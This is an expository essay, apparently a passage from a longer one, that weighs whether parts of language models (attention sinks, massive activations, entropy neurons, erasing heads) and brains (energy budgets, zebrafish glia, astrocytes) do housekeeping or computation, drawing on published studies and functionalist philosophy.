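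Failing to explain activity with our variables has been a poor reason to call it noise. In the mice, much of the supposed noise varied with movements that nobody had filmed before, and in the monkeys it varied with the image on the retina. Assuming that an unexplained signal contributes to the computation is no better, since it may be a copy that nothing else uses.

Brains contain real randomness, for example in the release of chemicals at synapses. A language model's runs are repeatable, so the error can be called noise only if it neither informs the answer nor supports the system. Removing the error makes the model's loss worse, so the error as a whole must do at least one of these, but this result doesn't show which.

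Activation patching could help decide whether the error is noise. If swapping the errors of a contrast pair changes the answer, and the patched state stays within the model's normal range, the answer depends on information in the error. If deleting the error does damage but swapping it does not, the error is probably support. A researcher could call it noise for that task only if neither test had an effect over many prompts, including tests that swap the features at the same time, because an intact feature can mask the loss of the same information from the error.

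For a brain, Wang and colleagues suggest disturbing activity only along chosen directions, by imaging neurons and stimulating selected ones while the animal performs the task. Suppose the mouse's choice depends on the difference between the spike counts of the two neurons with opposite preferences. Adding 4 spikes to both neurons doesn't change the choice, but adding 4 only to the one that prefers the right turns a typical "left" response into a typical "right" one. The second result shows that the stimulation was strong enough to affect the choice, which makes the lack of an effect in the shared direction convincing.

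## Which parts of a language model do housekeeping?

Attention sinks are the best-supported candidates for housekeeping. They are tokens, usually the first, that take up a head's spare attention. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 200 studies and describes sinks in old and new language models and in image models. Xiao and colleagues found in 2023 that language models break down on long texts if they drop the seemingly dispensable first token from memory to save space.

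### How an attention head does nothing

An attention head can add almost nothing to the residual stream by attending to a token whose value vector is close to zero, even though it cannot give every token zero weight.

Suppose a head compares the current position with 100 ordinary tokens and one sink. Each ordinary token has a raw score of 0, and the sink has 8.5. Softmax then gives the sink 98% of the attention and each ordinary token about 0.02%, or 2% for all 100 together. If no ordinary value vector is longer than 10 and the sink's is zero, the head's output is at most 0.02 × 10 = 0.2 long. Without the sink, the head would output the average of the 100 value vectors, which could be up to 10 long. If the sink's value vector instead had a length of 10, the sink would contribute a vector 9.8 long, so the head's output would still be large.

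Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, give the general rule. Let the sink receive at least $1-\epsilon$ of the attention, let $V_{\max}$ be the length of the longest value vector, and let the head's output be no longer than $\delta$. The other tokens contribute at most $\epsilon V_{\max}$, so the sink's value vector $v_s$ must satisfy

$$\|v_s\| \le \frac{\delta + \epsilon V_{\max}}{1-\epsilon}.$$

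If the sink takes 98% of the attention, the longest value vector has length 10, and the output is no longer than 0.1, then the sink's value vector can be at most about 0.31 long. If the sink takes all the attention, the output is exactly zero only when the sink's value vector is exactly zero.

A sink can also have a sizeable value vector, and the head then adds nearly the same vector at every position. Fesser and colleagues call this a *broadcast* sink and found both kinds in vision transformers. They then altered the sinks and measured how much the network's final description of the image changed.

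Setting a no-op sink's value to zero changed little, since it was almost zero already. Blocking attention to the sink did much more damage, because softmax then moved that attention to tokens with ordinary values. Setting a broadcast sink's value to zero did matter. But replacing it with a broadcast sink's value from a different image had a much smaller effect than replacing it with an ordinary token's value, so most of what these sinks broadcast seems to be the same for every image. Both kinds of sink therefore look like support. But in an artificial task that required copying one token's content to all the others, a broadcast sink carried that content, so broadcasting can also be computation.

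Heads seem to use no-op sinks to switch off. Fesser and colleagues trained an image model with gates that gave heads another way to do this, by scaling down their output directly. No-op sinks fell from 0.25 per image to none, though broadcast sinks rose from 0.09 to 3.80.

### When softmax makes a sink necessary

Ran-Milo (2026), in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, proved that a softmax model cannot do some tasks without attention sinks. In the task Ran-Milo analysed, each sequence starts with a token that has no content, and one later token, at a random position, is a trigger. The model must output the average of all the tokens so far except the start token when it reaches the trigger, and zero at every other position.

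The main theorem covers a model with a single attention layer. For any small $\epsilon$ and $\delta$, there is an error level below which every such model must, with probability at least $1-\delta$, put at least $1-\epsilon$ of its attention on the start token at every position except the trigger.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that at some ordinary position the model gives a noticeable share of its attention to an ordinary token. The output there must be zero, so that token's value vector must be close to zero. But the model uses the same value vectors at the trigger, where its output has to reflect each token's content, so the vector cannot be close to zero. Nearly all the attention at ordinary positions must therefore go to the start token, which has no content to carry and so can have a value vector close to zero.

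Ran-Milo also showed that the difficulty comes from forcing the weights to have a fixed total. ReLU attention replaces softmax with a function that turns negative scores into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Ran-Milo's version then divides the results by the number of tokens after the start token. If every such token has a score of 1 at the trigger and 0 elsewhere, the model outputs the exact average at the trigger and exactly zero everywhere else, without attending to the start token. As the theory predicts, small networks that Ran-Milo trained on sequences of 16 tokens formed strong sinks with softmax and none with ReLU.

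For models with several layers, the theorem guarantees only that some layer has a sink at some position. In a trained softmax model with four layers of four heads each, one head had no sink. The theorem also applies only to tasks of this kind, in which a model must sometimes write nothing.

### One head, two states

Real models contain attention heads that become active only when a trigger appears. Ran-Milo describes two that other researchers discovered. One, in Gemma 7B, responds to apostrophes and otherwise attends to the start token. The other, in Llama 2-7B, is active on computer code and attends to the first token on ordinary prose.

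Both heads do more than housekeeping. The sink's value vector is support, because it is nearly the same for every text. But whether a head attends to the sink depends on the text and changes what the head writes. Switching between the two states is therefore computation for any task that depends on the trigger. Housekeeping describes a head's resting state. A researcher who tested the Llama head only on encyclopedia articles would see just that state.

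A head can attend mostly to the start token and still affect the model's predictions. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Retrieval and competition*, studied ESM2-8M, a small model that predicts hidden amino acids in proteins. Nearly all proteins begin with the amino acid methionine, and the model predicts methionine when the first position is hidden. One head in its last layer attends almost only to the start token, but the value vector at that token raises the score for methionine. Disabling the head at the hidden position stopped the model from predicting methionine in about 65% of the sequences, and blocking only the head's attention to the start token had nearly the same effect.

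This head reads the same thing in every protein, but how strongly it attends to the start token depends on the position of the hidden amino acid. The head therefore performs computation if the task is to predict amino acids at different positions. It does not help distinguish proteins that begin with methionine from those that do not, and the model predicted methionine for most of the 500 proteins that begin with another amino acid.

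### Massive activations

In many language models, the sink token's state contains a few enormous numbers. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* that at most four of the roughly 40,000 numbers in a middle layer of LLaMA2-7B were this large. The largest was about 2,600, and the median size of all the numbers was 0.2. The enormous numbers always occurred in the same two coordinates, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. They appeared suddenly in layer 2 and stayed nearly constant until layer 30. Across 100 texts, the largest varied by about 5%.

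When Sun and colleagues set these few massive activations to zero in the layer where they first appear, the model's average accuracy on five question-answering tests fell from 69.0% to 36.8%. Setting the same number of ordinary activations to zero had no effect. When they set the massive activations to their average values, accuracy was 68.9%. The model's accuracy therefore depends on the level of these activations but not on their variation, as with the constant part in the earlier yes-or-no example.

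The level matters because layer normalisation divides a state by its overall size before attention reads it. At a sink token, a few numbers are so much larger than the rest that the normalised state is almost the same for every text, and so are its key and value vectors. The key attracts attention, and the value vector adds almost the same amount at each later position. Sun and colleagues call this an *implicit bias*, a fixed term that the model builds from an ordinary token.

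They tested this idea by giving each head of a GPT-2 model an extra key $k'$ and an extra value $v'$, which training could adjust but which did not depend on the text. The head's weighted average at position $t$ became

$$o_t = a'_t\,v' + \sum_{j \le t} a_{tj}\,v_j, \qquad a'_t + \sum_{j \le t} a_{tj} = 1,$$

where $a'_t$ is the attention on the extra key. This model performed as well as a standard one and formed no massive activations. A third model, which instead had an extra sink token at the start of every text, still formed them. An extra token gives spare attention somewhere to go, but the network must still produce a suitable key and value for it in every layer. Sun and colleagues could afford to test only small models.

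### Which comes first?

In Ran-Milo's proof, softmax is the reason for sinks. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, argue instead that massive activations cause sinks. In Qwen3-4B, the massive activation appears abruptly in the MLP of layer 7, and strong sinks follow in layer 8. But Shi and colleagues also mention a sink in layer 7's attention, which runs before that layer's MLP, and they attribute it to a rigid state already present in the residual stream.

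Other evidence counts against massive activations being the root cause of sinks. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos, 2026) reports that Chen and colleagues suppressed massive activations by changing how training signals flow through the value vectors, but the sinks persisted. Ran-Milo's single-layer networks also formed sinks, although they had no earlier layer to produce a massive activation.

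Chen and colleagues propose instead that massive activations protect training from a side effect of sinks. Training adjusts a network using gradients, which measure how much the error would change if each number changed slightly. Every position that attends to the sink sends a gradient back to it, so gradients add up there. Normalisation divides these gradients by the overall size of the sink token's state, so a large state keeps them small.

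McClendon and colleagues found support for this in a model with 51 million parameters. They removed the largest coordinates of the sink's state one at a time, and the gradient multiplied by the size of the state stayed between 0.89 and 0.95. Removing the massive activation changed the overall size by only about 5%, so it is one contributor among several. They also showed that *weight decay*, which shrinks a network's weights slightly at each training step, limits the growth of its activations. The massive activation's peak was roughly proportional to $1/\sqrt{\lambda}$, where $\lambda$ is the decay strength, so quadrupling the decay would roughly halve the peak.

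Chance during training determines which coordinates hold the massive activations. In three versions of Pythia-410m that differed only in their random starting point, the three largest coordinates had no overlap. This fits the idea that massive activations play a supporting role, since the coordinates that hold them do not stand for anything in the text.

The rival accounts of attention sinks conflict less than they seem to. Softmax explains why a head may need somewhere to put spare attention, and massive activations explain how that place arises in many large models. Softmax seems the more basic cause, because sinks can exist without massive activations.

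### Weakening the sink

Shi and colleagues also tried weakening the sinks. From layer 7 onwards, they zeroed some coordinates of the first token's state before attention used it, starting with those that normalisation amplifies most. The table gives average scores on five tests for a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B.

| Share of coordinates set to zero | Only when running the model | During fine-tuning as well |
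|---|---|---|
| None | 64.4 | 64.4 |
| 10% | 64.9 | 64.9 |
| 30% | 64.9 | 64.7 |
| 50% | 64.7 | 64.8 |
| 70% | 64.6 | 64.9 |
| 100% | 37.9 | 62.2 |

Weakening the sink improved performance by at most half a point, while setting the first token's state to zero lowered it by more than 26 points. Shi and colleagues conclude that sinks encode useful signals and do harm only when they are too rigid. But the results do not show that the signals carry information, because setting the state to zero also removes any constant level the model might need. The slight improvement from weakening the sink is also compatible with the sink being support, just as a computer may run slightly better with its cooling fan turned down a little.

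The last row of the table suggests that removing the first token's state lowered the model's performance mostly because the loss was sudden. When the model was fine-tuned without that state, it ended up only about 2 points below normal, much as the zebra finches' song recovered once HVC had adjusted to the loss of Nif. Full removal also did not lower every score. In a version of the model fine-tuned on mathematics, accuracy fell from 43.0% to 38.3% on one set of problems but went from 20.3% to 20.9% on an easier set.

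### Neurons that adjust confidence

Some neurons change how confident a model is without changing which token it ranks first. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, showed how these *entropy neurons* work. They are in the last MLP and have large output weights, yet they have almost no direct effect on the logits. In GPT-2 Small, the state has 768 dimensions, and the matrix that turns it into logits maps about a dozen directions almost to zero. Entropy neurons write almost entirely in those directions. Their output makes the state larger, so the final layer normalisation divides it by a larger number, and all the logits shrink together.

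For example, logits of 4, 2 and 0 give probabilities of 87%, 12% and 2%. If the neurons double the size of the state, the logits become 2, 1 and 0, and the probabilities become 67%, 24% and 9%. The order stays the same, but the probabilities are much more even. To do this, the neurons have to add a vector at right angles to the state and about 1.7 times as long.

Stolfo and colleagues tested the mechanism with a form of causal mediation. They replaced each neuron's activity with its average, once with normalisation working as usual and once with the normalisation divisor held at its original value. For 100 random neurons, the two versions had about the same effect on the model's loss. For six entropy neurons, holding the divisor fixed removed a substantial part of the effect, and in some cases most of it.

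*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) supports this account. Ablating the three strongest of these neurons in GPT-2 Medium changed the entropy of its predictions far more than their loss. Versions of GPT-2 without layer normalisation are overconfident, and the neurons in them have no divisor to act on. But disabling these neurons does not fully explain the overconfidence. Ablating three of them in a GPT-2 Small model with layer normalisation gave it the same entropy as the version without layer normalisation, but the two models' losses still differed by about 2%.

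The activity of entropy neurons depends on the text. Stolfo and colleagues gave GPT-2 Small passages of 100 tokens that then repeated word for word. During the repetition, the model can predict each token by copying, because its *induction heads* find what followed the same token earlier. One entropy neuron became more active during the repetition. When they stopped its activity from rising above its usual level, the entropy of the model's predictions fell by up to 70%. Disabling one induction head made the neuron much less active, so the neuron was responding to a signal about the text. By making the model less confident, the neuron slightly worsened correct predictions but prevented large losses on confident mistakes. *INTRYGUE* (2026) reports a similar role in question answering, where ablating 30 entropy neurons consistently lowered the entropy, while ablating 50 random neurons from the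 same layer made almost no difference.

These neurons resemble the chandelier cells that control gain in the cortex. They respond to activity in the network and adjust the strength of its output without favouring a particular answer. They are support if the task is to name the most likely token, but they compute part of the answer if the task is to give the right probabilities. They also matter when a program draws the next token at random according to its probability, as chatbots often do. In the example above, they double the chance of drawing the second token.

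Entropy neurons may also have some effect on how tokens are ranked. *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) links these neurons to conflicts between information in a prompt and what a model learned in training, and measures how often ablating them switches an answer from one source to the other. Shrinking every logit by the same factor cannot reorder the tokens, so any switch in the top-ranked token must come from the small part of the neurons' output that reaches the logits, or from a fixed term that some versions of layer normalisation add after dividing.

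Stolfo and colleagues also found *token frequency neurons*, which raise or lower each token's logit according to how common the token is. These neurons affect confidence too, but they raise some tokens' logits relative to others, so they can help select the answer.

A model's confidence often changes when developers turn it from a base model into an assistant. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) found largely the same entropy neurons, with similar weights, before and after this step, and infers that these neurons cannot explain the change. That doesn't follow, because earlier layers could activate the same neurons more strongly.

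### Heads that erase earlier outputs

The residual stream has limited room, and Elhage and colleagues suspected that some parts of a model clear out what others have written. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found a clear case in a language model with four layers. To measure how much of one head's output $b$ remains in a later state $a$, they used the ratio

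$$\frac{a \cdot b}{\|b\|^2},$$

which is 1 if all of the output is still there and 0 if none is. For one head in the first layer, the ratio stayed near 1 through the second layer and then fell to 0.12 after the attention heads of the third. Six of the eight heads there wrote in the opposite direction and together removed about 91% of the first head's output.

These heads were responding to the earlier output. When Janiak and colleagues subtracted that output from the input to the later heads' value vectors, the heads stopped erasing it, and 91% of it was still in the stream after the third layer's attention.

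Erasure can mislead a researcher who judges a head by its output alone. *Direct logit attribution* multiplies a head's output by the final matrix, as if no later layer would alter it. Janiak and colleagues gave the model a sentence about a cupboard that ended "either on the top or on the", and it predicted "bottom". By direct logit attribution, the first-layer head appeared to favour "bottom" over "top". But the apparent effect was just as strong when the head received unrelated text, so it was not using the sentence to choose the word. Other heads with high attribution scores lost much of their apparent effect under the same test.

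The erasing heads are plausibly housekeeping, since the earlier head's apparent preference hardly depends on the text. Their output varies with what the earlier head wrote, but that alone does not make it part of the answer. Janiak and colleagues measured what remained in the stream, so we still need to test whether the model's predictions change when the erasure fails.

Deleting information that later parts have already used can be harmless. *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes* (2026) examined 17 small networks that sort in two stages. Deleting the first attention output just after the next MLP had read it left at least 98.5% of predictions unchanged in every network. The researchers then deleted that MLP's own output just before the final step. At least 91% of predictions stayed the same in 12 networks, but only 2% to 47% did in the other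 five. A head that erased the MLP's output would therefore be doing housekeeping in the first 12 networks, but in the other five it would remove information still needed for the answer.

Models seem to need massive activations even when they have a better way to erase. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) tested a design with two residual streams. Layers can erase from one stream but only add to the other, which is the only one that feeds the output.

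### Roles that change with the task

A head's role can change even when the facts in the prompt stay the same. In *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, Mohapatra and Bassett (2026) gave models prompts that stated whether the links from A to B, B to C, and A to C were each present. They used two questions, one about whether both steps of the path from A through B to C were present and one about the direct link from A to C.

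One experiment pushed a single head's output slightly up and down and measured how later parts of the model responded. In Falcon-H1-1.5B, the smallest of the five models tested, changing the question from the path to the direct link more than doubled one head's influence on a later head and nearly eliminated its influence on another.

In Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-14B, they also switched the task without changing the prompt. They calculated the average difference between the model's internal states when it had to read fact 2 and when it had to read fact 1. They then added this difference to an early state while the prompt still asked for fact 1. On all 512 prompts where the two facts required different answers, each model gave the answer for fact 2. On another 512 prompts, where both facts required the same answer, both models still answered correctly. Random changes to the early state changed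 no answers.

The same heads now responded to a different fact. Mohapatra and Bassett measured what share of a head's total response to changes in the three facts came from fact 2. For one late head in Gemma, this share rose by 97 percentage points, so it was at most 3% before. A researcher who changed only fact 2 while the model was reading fact 1 would have seen almost no response and might have concluded that the head was unrelated to fact 2.

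Neither of the two heads tested controlled the answer on its own. Restoring one head to its earlier output, while the rest of the model stayed in the switched state, undid less than 2% of the shift in the answer's score. The experiment is therefore much better evidence that these heads carry the relevant fact than that the model depends on either of them.

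## Does the brain have parts that only do housekeeping?

Much of the brain's activity is housekeeping, but few of its parts seem to do only that. Astrocytes help feed and protect neurons, but they can also make an animal stop what it is doing. They do this by releasing the molecule that cells use as fuel.

### What the brain spends on upkeep

That fuel is ATP, which cells make mostly from glucose and oxygen. Measuring how much of the brain's ATP goes to upkeep and how much to signalling would give a rough measure of how much of the brain's work is housekeeping. Several researchers have tried, but their estimates disagree.

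In 2008 the radiologist Wei Chen and colleagues used a scanner tuned to the phosphorus atoms in ATP to measure how fast rats' brains produced it. According to Scientific American's *Why Does the Brain Need So Much Power?*, unconscious rats made 50% less ATP than mildly anaesthetised ones. Chen thought most of the ATP that the unconscious rats still made went to "housekeeping", and speculated that housekeeping would use a third of the ATP in a fully awake brain. This extrapolation implies that an awake rat produces about one and a half times as much ATP as a mildly anaesthetised one.

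Lennie (2003), in *The Cost of Cortical Computation*, estimated that about half of the energy in the human neocortex, which makes up most of the cortex, is used for functions unrelated to signalling, such as moving materials along the cell's fibres and general metabolism. Lennie started from brain scans of glucose use, which imply that the neocortex consumes about $3.4 \times 10^{21}$ molecules of ATP a minute. Drugs that disable the pump that moves sodium and potassium across cell membranes cut the brain's energy use by about half, so Lennie assigned half the total to the pump. Maintaining the resting voltage of neurons takes 28% of the total, maintaining that of glia takes 10%, and restoring the balance of sodium and potassium after spikes takes 13%.

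Wei Chen's estimate that upkeep takes a third of the brain's energy is further from Lennie's estimate of a half than it looks, because Lennie's leaves out the energy neurons use to maintain their resting voltages. Wei Chen's presumably includes that energy, since an unconscious rat's neurons still have to maintain those voltages. If we add it to Lennie's half, upkeep takes more than 85% of the energy.

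Some of the remaining gap comes from differences between species. By Lennie's figures, a spike uses 3.3 times as much energy in human cortex as in rat cortex, because human neurons have longer fibres and more synapses, yet a gram of human cortex uses only a third as much glucose. These figures allow human cortex an average of only 0.16 spikes per neuron per second, whereas an influential energy budget for rat cortex was based on a rate of 4. According to the review *Synapses*, spikes made up 47% of that rat budget, the currents they cause in receiving cells 34%, resting voltages 13%, and the handling of transmitter and calcium 6%. These shares add up to 100% without including general upkeep. Researchers later lowered the figure for spikes, which had been based on measurements from the giant axons of squid.

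Lennie's calculation may also have underestimated the energy used for signalling. *Constancy and trade-offs in the neuroanatomical and metabolic design*, another review, suggests that the early calculations assumed too low a chance that a spike releases transmitter at a synapse, and so underestimated how much energy synapses use. It also cites work by Hyder and colleagues in rats and humans that put non-signalling energy at about a fifth of the total.

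Levy and Calvert (2020), in *Computation in the human cerebral cortex uses less than 0.2 watts*, instead separate computation within neurons from communication between them, and find that long-distance communication uses over 20 times as much energy as computation. The 0.2 watts for computation is about 1% of the 20 watts usually quoted for the whole brain. But the other 99% is not all housekeeping. A spike that carries the side of a light to the motor areas counts as communication in this budget, even though it varies with the light and changes which button the monkey presses. Computer chips have a similar imbalance: *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* (2026) cites an estimate that fetching two numbers from memory can take about 64,000 times as much energy as adding them. The fetching isn't housekeeping either, because a chip that fetched the wrong numbers would give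 the wrong sum.

### Why thinking hard costs so little

In *The metabolic costs of cognition*, Jamadar, Behler and colleagues (2025) reviewed measurements of the brain's energy use during tasks and at rest. According to Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take To Think?*, they concluded that effortful, goal-directed thought uses only about 5% more energy than rest. Measuring ATP directly in a living human brain is too invasive, so the studies they reviewed tracked glucose use and blood flow.

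The increase can be much larger in a single region. Lennie cites measurements in which glucose use in visual cortex rose by about 50% when people went from darkness or closed eyes to watching a rich flickering display.

Subtracting the brain's energy use at rest from its use during a task removes whatever the two conditions share, as a contrast pair does in a language model, so the 5% difference doesn't capture all of the brain's computation. People at rest remember, plan their dinner and notice a pain in the hip. Their brains also track temperature, blood sugar and heart rate, and adjust the body accordingly. The neuroscientist Jordan Theriault speculates that the brain uses most of its baseline energy to predict what the body will need next. If so, a large part of that energy goes to computation, though not for the experimenter's task.

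Even a perfect energy budget could not identify the parts that compute, because energy use does not measure information. Suppose one neuron fires 10 spikes when a light is on the left and 2 when it is on the right, while a second neuron does the reverse. Each neuron carries one bit about the light, and together they may determine which button a monkey presses. But the pair fires 12 spikes on every trial, so if every spike uses the same amount of energy, their total energy use carries no information about the light. Experimenters have to record, silence and stimulate a cell to find out whether it computes.

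### Glia that make a fish give up

Zebrafish larvae swim along with moving scenery, which keeps them in place in a current. In 2019 Mu and colleagues put larvae in a virtual reality where swimming sometimes had no effect on the scene. The fish eventually gave up and stopped moving for tens of seconds. Neurons that release noradrenaline, a chemical involved in arousal, responded to the failed attempts. As the failures mounted, calcium built up in the fish's radial astroglia, which resemble mammalian astrocytes. Mu and colleagues destroyed some cells and activated others, and found that the noradrenaline neurons drove the glia and that the glia suppressed swimming. They concluded that the glia accumulate evidence that swimming is futile.

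That left open how glia, which don't fire spikes, stop a fish from swimming. Chen, Duque and colleagues (2025) traced the steps in *Norepinephrine changes behavioral state through astroglial purinergic signaling*. They held larval fish in a gel, leaving the tails free, and projected a moving pattern beneath them. In some periods the pattern responded to each tail movement as if the fish had moved forward, and in others tail movements had no effect on it. When the pattern stopped responding, the fish first swam harder and then gave up.

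Chen and colleagues used fluorescent sensors and saw calcium rise inside the glia during futile swimming, then ATP rise outside them. ATP rose every time glial calcium did, but neuronal activity did not reliably predict a rise in ATP. Activating the glia raised ATP even when a drug had blocked the neurons' spikes. Enzymes outside the cells turn the ATP into adenosine, which activates hindbrain neurons that suppress swimming.

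Drugs that act on different steps of this chain separated the two phases of the behaviour.

| Intervention | Swimming harder at first | Giving up |
|---|---|---|
| Block the receptors through which noradrenaline activates glia | no clear change | less |
| Block a second type of noradrenaline receptor | much weaker | no clear change on average |
| Block adenosine receptors with caffeine | no clear change | less |
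| Release extra ATP | no clear change | sooner |

Drugs can reach many kinds of cell, so Chen and colleagues also bred fish whose glia made an extra pump that removes calcium. Futile swimming raised glial calcium and ATP less in these fish, and they stayed passive for less time, though they otherwise behaved like their siblings. Conversely, stimulating the glia with light made fish give up.

The evidence for the glia's role is stronger than the evidence that area LIP adds up information for a monkey's decision, because recording, silencing and stimulation all support the same conclusion. Blocking the glia's noradrenaline receptors is also unusually similar to activation patching. The drug greatly reduced the rise in calcium and ATP during futile swimming, but did not change either signal while swimming worked. This gave the glia roughly the activity they would have had if swimming were working,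 while the fish could still see that it wasn't. The fish gave up less, so part of the effect of failure on behaviour passes through the glia.

Some links are less certain. Caffeine weakened the activity of the swim-suppressing neurons but didn't abolish it, so the dose may have been too low or a second route may exist. To test the glia's effect on these neurons, Chen and colleagues chemically activated glia across large parts of the brain, so other regions may also have been involved.

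### Particular content or a general state?

The glia meet both conditions for computing in the choice between swimming on and giving up, because their activity depends on whether swimming works and changes what the fish does. But their causal specificity is low. It can be at most 1 bit, like that of a radio's power switch, because there are only two outcomes. Chen and colleagues describe the activation of the glia as widespread and quite synchronised, which would make it a poor way to send different messages to different circuits. Nothing in the experiments suggests that the glia influence which way a fish swims.

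Unlike the switch, though, the glia respond to the task, because they turn on after failed attempts. Raising their calcium also shortened the period of vigorous swimming, and lowering it lengthened that period. The glia are computing in a task about whether to persist, but they would act as an enabling condition in a task about choosing left or right.

The same chain of signals occurs in other animals. In a companion study in mice, Lefton and colleagues found that noradrenaline's well-known weakening of excitatory synapses depends entirely on astrocytes and the adenosine made from their ATP. *More Than Mortar*, a review of glial biology, describes a similar chain in fly larvae. Chemicals related to noradrenaline raise calcium in the larvae's astrocytes, which then release a substance, possibly ATP, that acts on nearby dopamine neurons. Without this signal, the larvae do not follow smells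 or react to a startling touch normally. All of these are broad effects on how an animal behaves or how strongly its neurons affect one another.

Chen and colleagues suggest that the signal could become more specific at later steps. Brain regions might differ in how many adenosine receptors they have, or local neurons might make nearby glia more or less sensitive to noradrenaline. They did not test this.

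Astrocytes involved in memory are a better candidate for cells that carry particular content. In 2024 Williamson and colleagues marked the astrocytes in a mouse's hippocampus, an area important for memory, that had become active during a learning event. Reactivating those astrocytes later prompted the mouse to recall the event, and deleting one gene from them impaired recall. A set of astrocytes tied to one memory would carry much more specific content than the fish's glia, whose activity rises and falls together. The decisive test would be to activate different sets in the same animal and see whether different memories come back.

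### Cao's argument from entanglement

Chen and colleagues speculate that glia first regulated how excitable neurons are, and that this ability later evolved a role in controlling behaviour. If they are right, a form of housekeeping became part of a computation while remaining housekeeping. Cao (2022) argues in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism* that the brain is full of such cases because evolution has entangled its metabolic and signalling processes.

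Cao challenges a common assumption in the philosophy of mind. Functionalists hold that what makes something a pain or a belief is its causal role, meaning what causes it and what it does, rather than what it is made of. Many infer, as Hilary Putnam did in 1967, that very different materials could play the same role. The usual examples are things with one simple job, such as a mousetrap, which people can make from wood, wire or plastic because it only has to catch mice.

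A part with many jobs is harder to replace. *Is the mind a program?*, an online essay, quotes Cao's account of what ATP does besides supplying energy. ATP spreads waves of calcium from one astrocyte to the next. Outside cells it breaks down into adenosine, which inhibits neurons and seems to be one of the main causes of sleepiness. Inside neurons it is a source of another messenger, cyclic AMP, which can change the response to the next stimulus in under a second. Cyclic AMP also helps control calcium stores that affect how much transmitter a neuron releases. A substitute for ATP would have to do all of this while powering the cell. Cao concludes that the brain's functions limit what could perform them.

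One possible answer is to divide the jobs, powering an artificial neuron from a battery and using a separate chemical or wire for each signal. Cao discusses a related objection from Kenneth Aizawa and Carl Gillett, who argue that differences in one part of a system can make up for differences in another. But the jobs are linked. If adenosine comes from the ATP that cells release and break down, its level can reflect how active the tissue has been, and a substitute would have to reproduce that link. This makes replacement harder but doesn't prove it impossible.

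The philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta, whom Cao quotes, raises a different doubt. Living tissue constantly replaces its material, but its functions stay much the same, as a tornado keeps its spiral while air passes through it. The patterns that matter may therefore lie at a level above individual cells, where many chemical details make no difference.

Cao's claim concerns everything a typical brain does. Cao is agnostic or even optimistic about realising narrow abilities in other ways under restricted conditions, because far fewer of the brain's properties matter there. This fits the idea that whether something counts as computation or housekeeping depends on the task. Adenosine affects when an animal sleeps over a whole day, but its level hardly has time to change during a two-second choice between left and right.

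### Testing what a description can leave out

A functionalist can accept that biology is entangled and still ask which details are needed to describe the brain's computing. The test is *causal closure*. *Is the mind a program?* calls a simplified description closed if its present state predicts its next state without any lower-level detail. For example, a description in terms of spikes is closed if the present spikes are enough to predict the next ones, without information about transmitter molecules or blood flow.

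Mutual information gives a way to write this down. Let $z_t$ be the full physical state of the brain at time $t$, and let $a_t$ be the simplified state, including whatever reaches the senses. The description is closed if

$$I(a_{t+1};\, z_t \mid a_t) = 0.$$

This means that someone who knows the present simplified state learns nothing more about the next one from the remaining physical detail. The same formula works for a single detail. If $d_t$ is the local calcium level in astrocytes, then $I(a_{t+1}; d_t \mid a_t)$ is the number of bits of information about the next simplified state that a description loses by ignoring calcium.

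Suppose a neuron fires when its input from other neurons plus a contribution from a nearby astrocyte exceeds 5. If the astrocyte always contributes 2, we can leave it out and lower the threshold on input from other neurons to 3. Now suppose the astrocyte contributes 2 half of the time and 0 otherwise, independently of the neurons. An input of 4 from other neurons then makes the neuron fire only half of the time, and someone who ignores the astrocyte lacks one bit of information about whether it will fire.

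So a description can omit a detail that the brain cannot do without, as long as the detail stays constant.

No physical system passes the test perfectly. A reader of the essay pointed out that a laptop with a wiring fault fails it, although nobody would include the wiring in a description of the software. It is more useful to ask how much a description loses by leaving something out, which depends on the conditions.

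**Temperature** is a good candidate for housekeeping in mammals, because their bodies hold it nearly constant. According to *Energy efficiency and coding of neural network*, a stable temperature also keeps down the energy each spike needs. The brain does depend on temperature, since experimenters can silence cortex by cooling it. But within the normal range, temperature would mostly be a fixed part of the rule, like the astrocyte that always contributes 2. A fish's body takes on the temperature of the water, so a description that covers both warm and cold water may need to include temperature.

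Craver's example of a mental task performed without the usual increase in blood flow suggests that blood flow is only housekeeping in many tasks. According to *Energy paradox in REM sleep* (2026), ATP levels inside neurons stay stable when a mouse receives mild sensory stimulation, though they drop markedly during a seizure. They also differ between sleep and waking, as the title of *Intracellular ATP levels in mouse cortical excitatory neurons varies with sleep–wake states* indicates. A description of one choice by a healthy, awake mouse can therefore probably leave out ATP levels, though they probably need to be included when describing seizures or a whole night. Even in ordinary conditions, blood vessels may sometimes do more than housekeeping, since Cao cites evidence that they send signals to nerve fibres by releasing nitric oxide.

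**Astrocyte calcium** fails in the zebrafish. Two fish with the same spikes at one moment could behave differently a few seconds later if one had already built up more calcium through failed attempts. But the functionalist has a cheap repair. Because noradrenaline neurons drive the glia, a description that keeps a record of recent failures could predict the fish's behaviour without mentioning calcium. A running count might be enough:

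$$g_{t+1} = (1-k)\,g_t + f_t,$$

where $f_t$ is 1 after a failed attempt and 0 otherwise, and $k$ sets how quickly old failures fade. The fish gives up when $g$ passes a threshold. If the glia really act together, one such number could stand in for thousands of cells. The count would still do the glia's job, so this repair removes the calcium from the description but keeps the computation.

*Is the mind a program?* expresses doubt that repairs like this add up to a workable description of a whole brain. Each extra variable depends on others, such as ion channels and small changes in temperature, which a faithful description would also have to include. The essay adds that evolution had no reason to separate software from hardware, because a brain never has to run its program on a different machine. Some readers replied that fluctuations in ATP may only be a source of error, and that the brain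 may have enough redundancy to compute the same thing without them.

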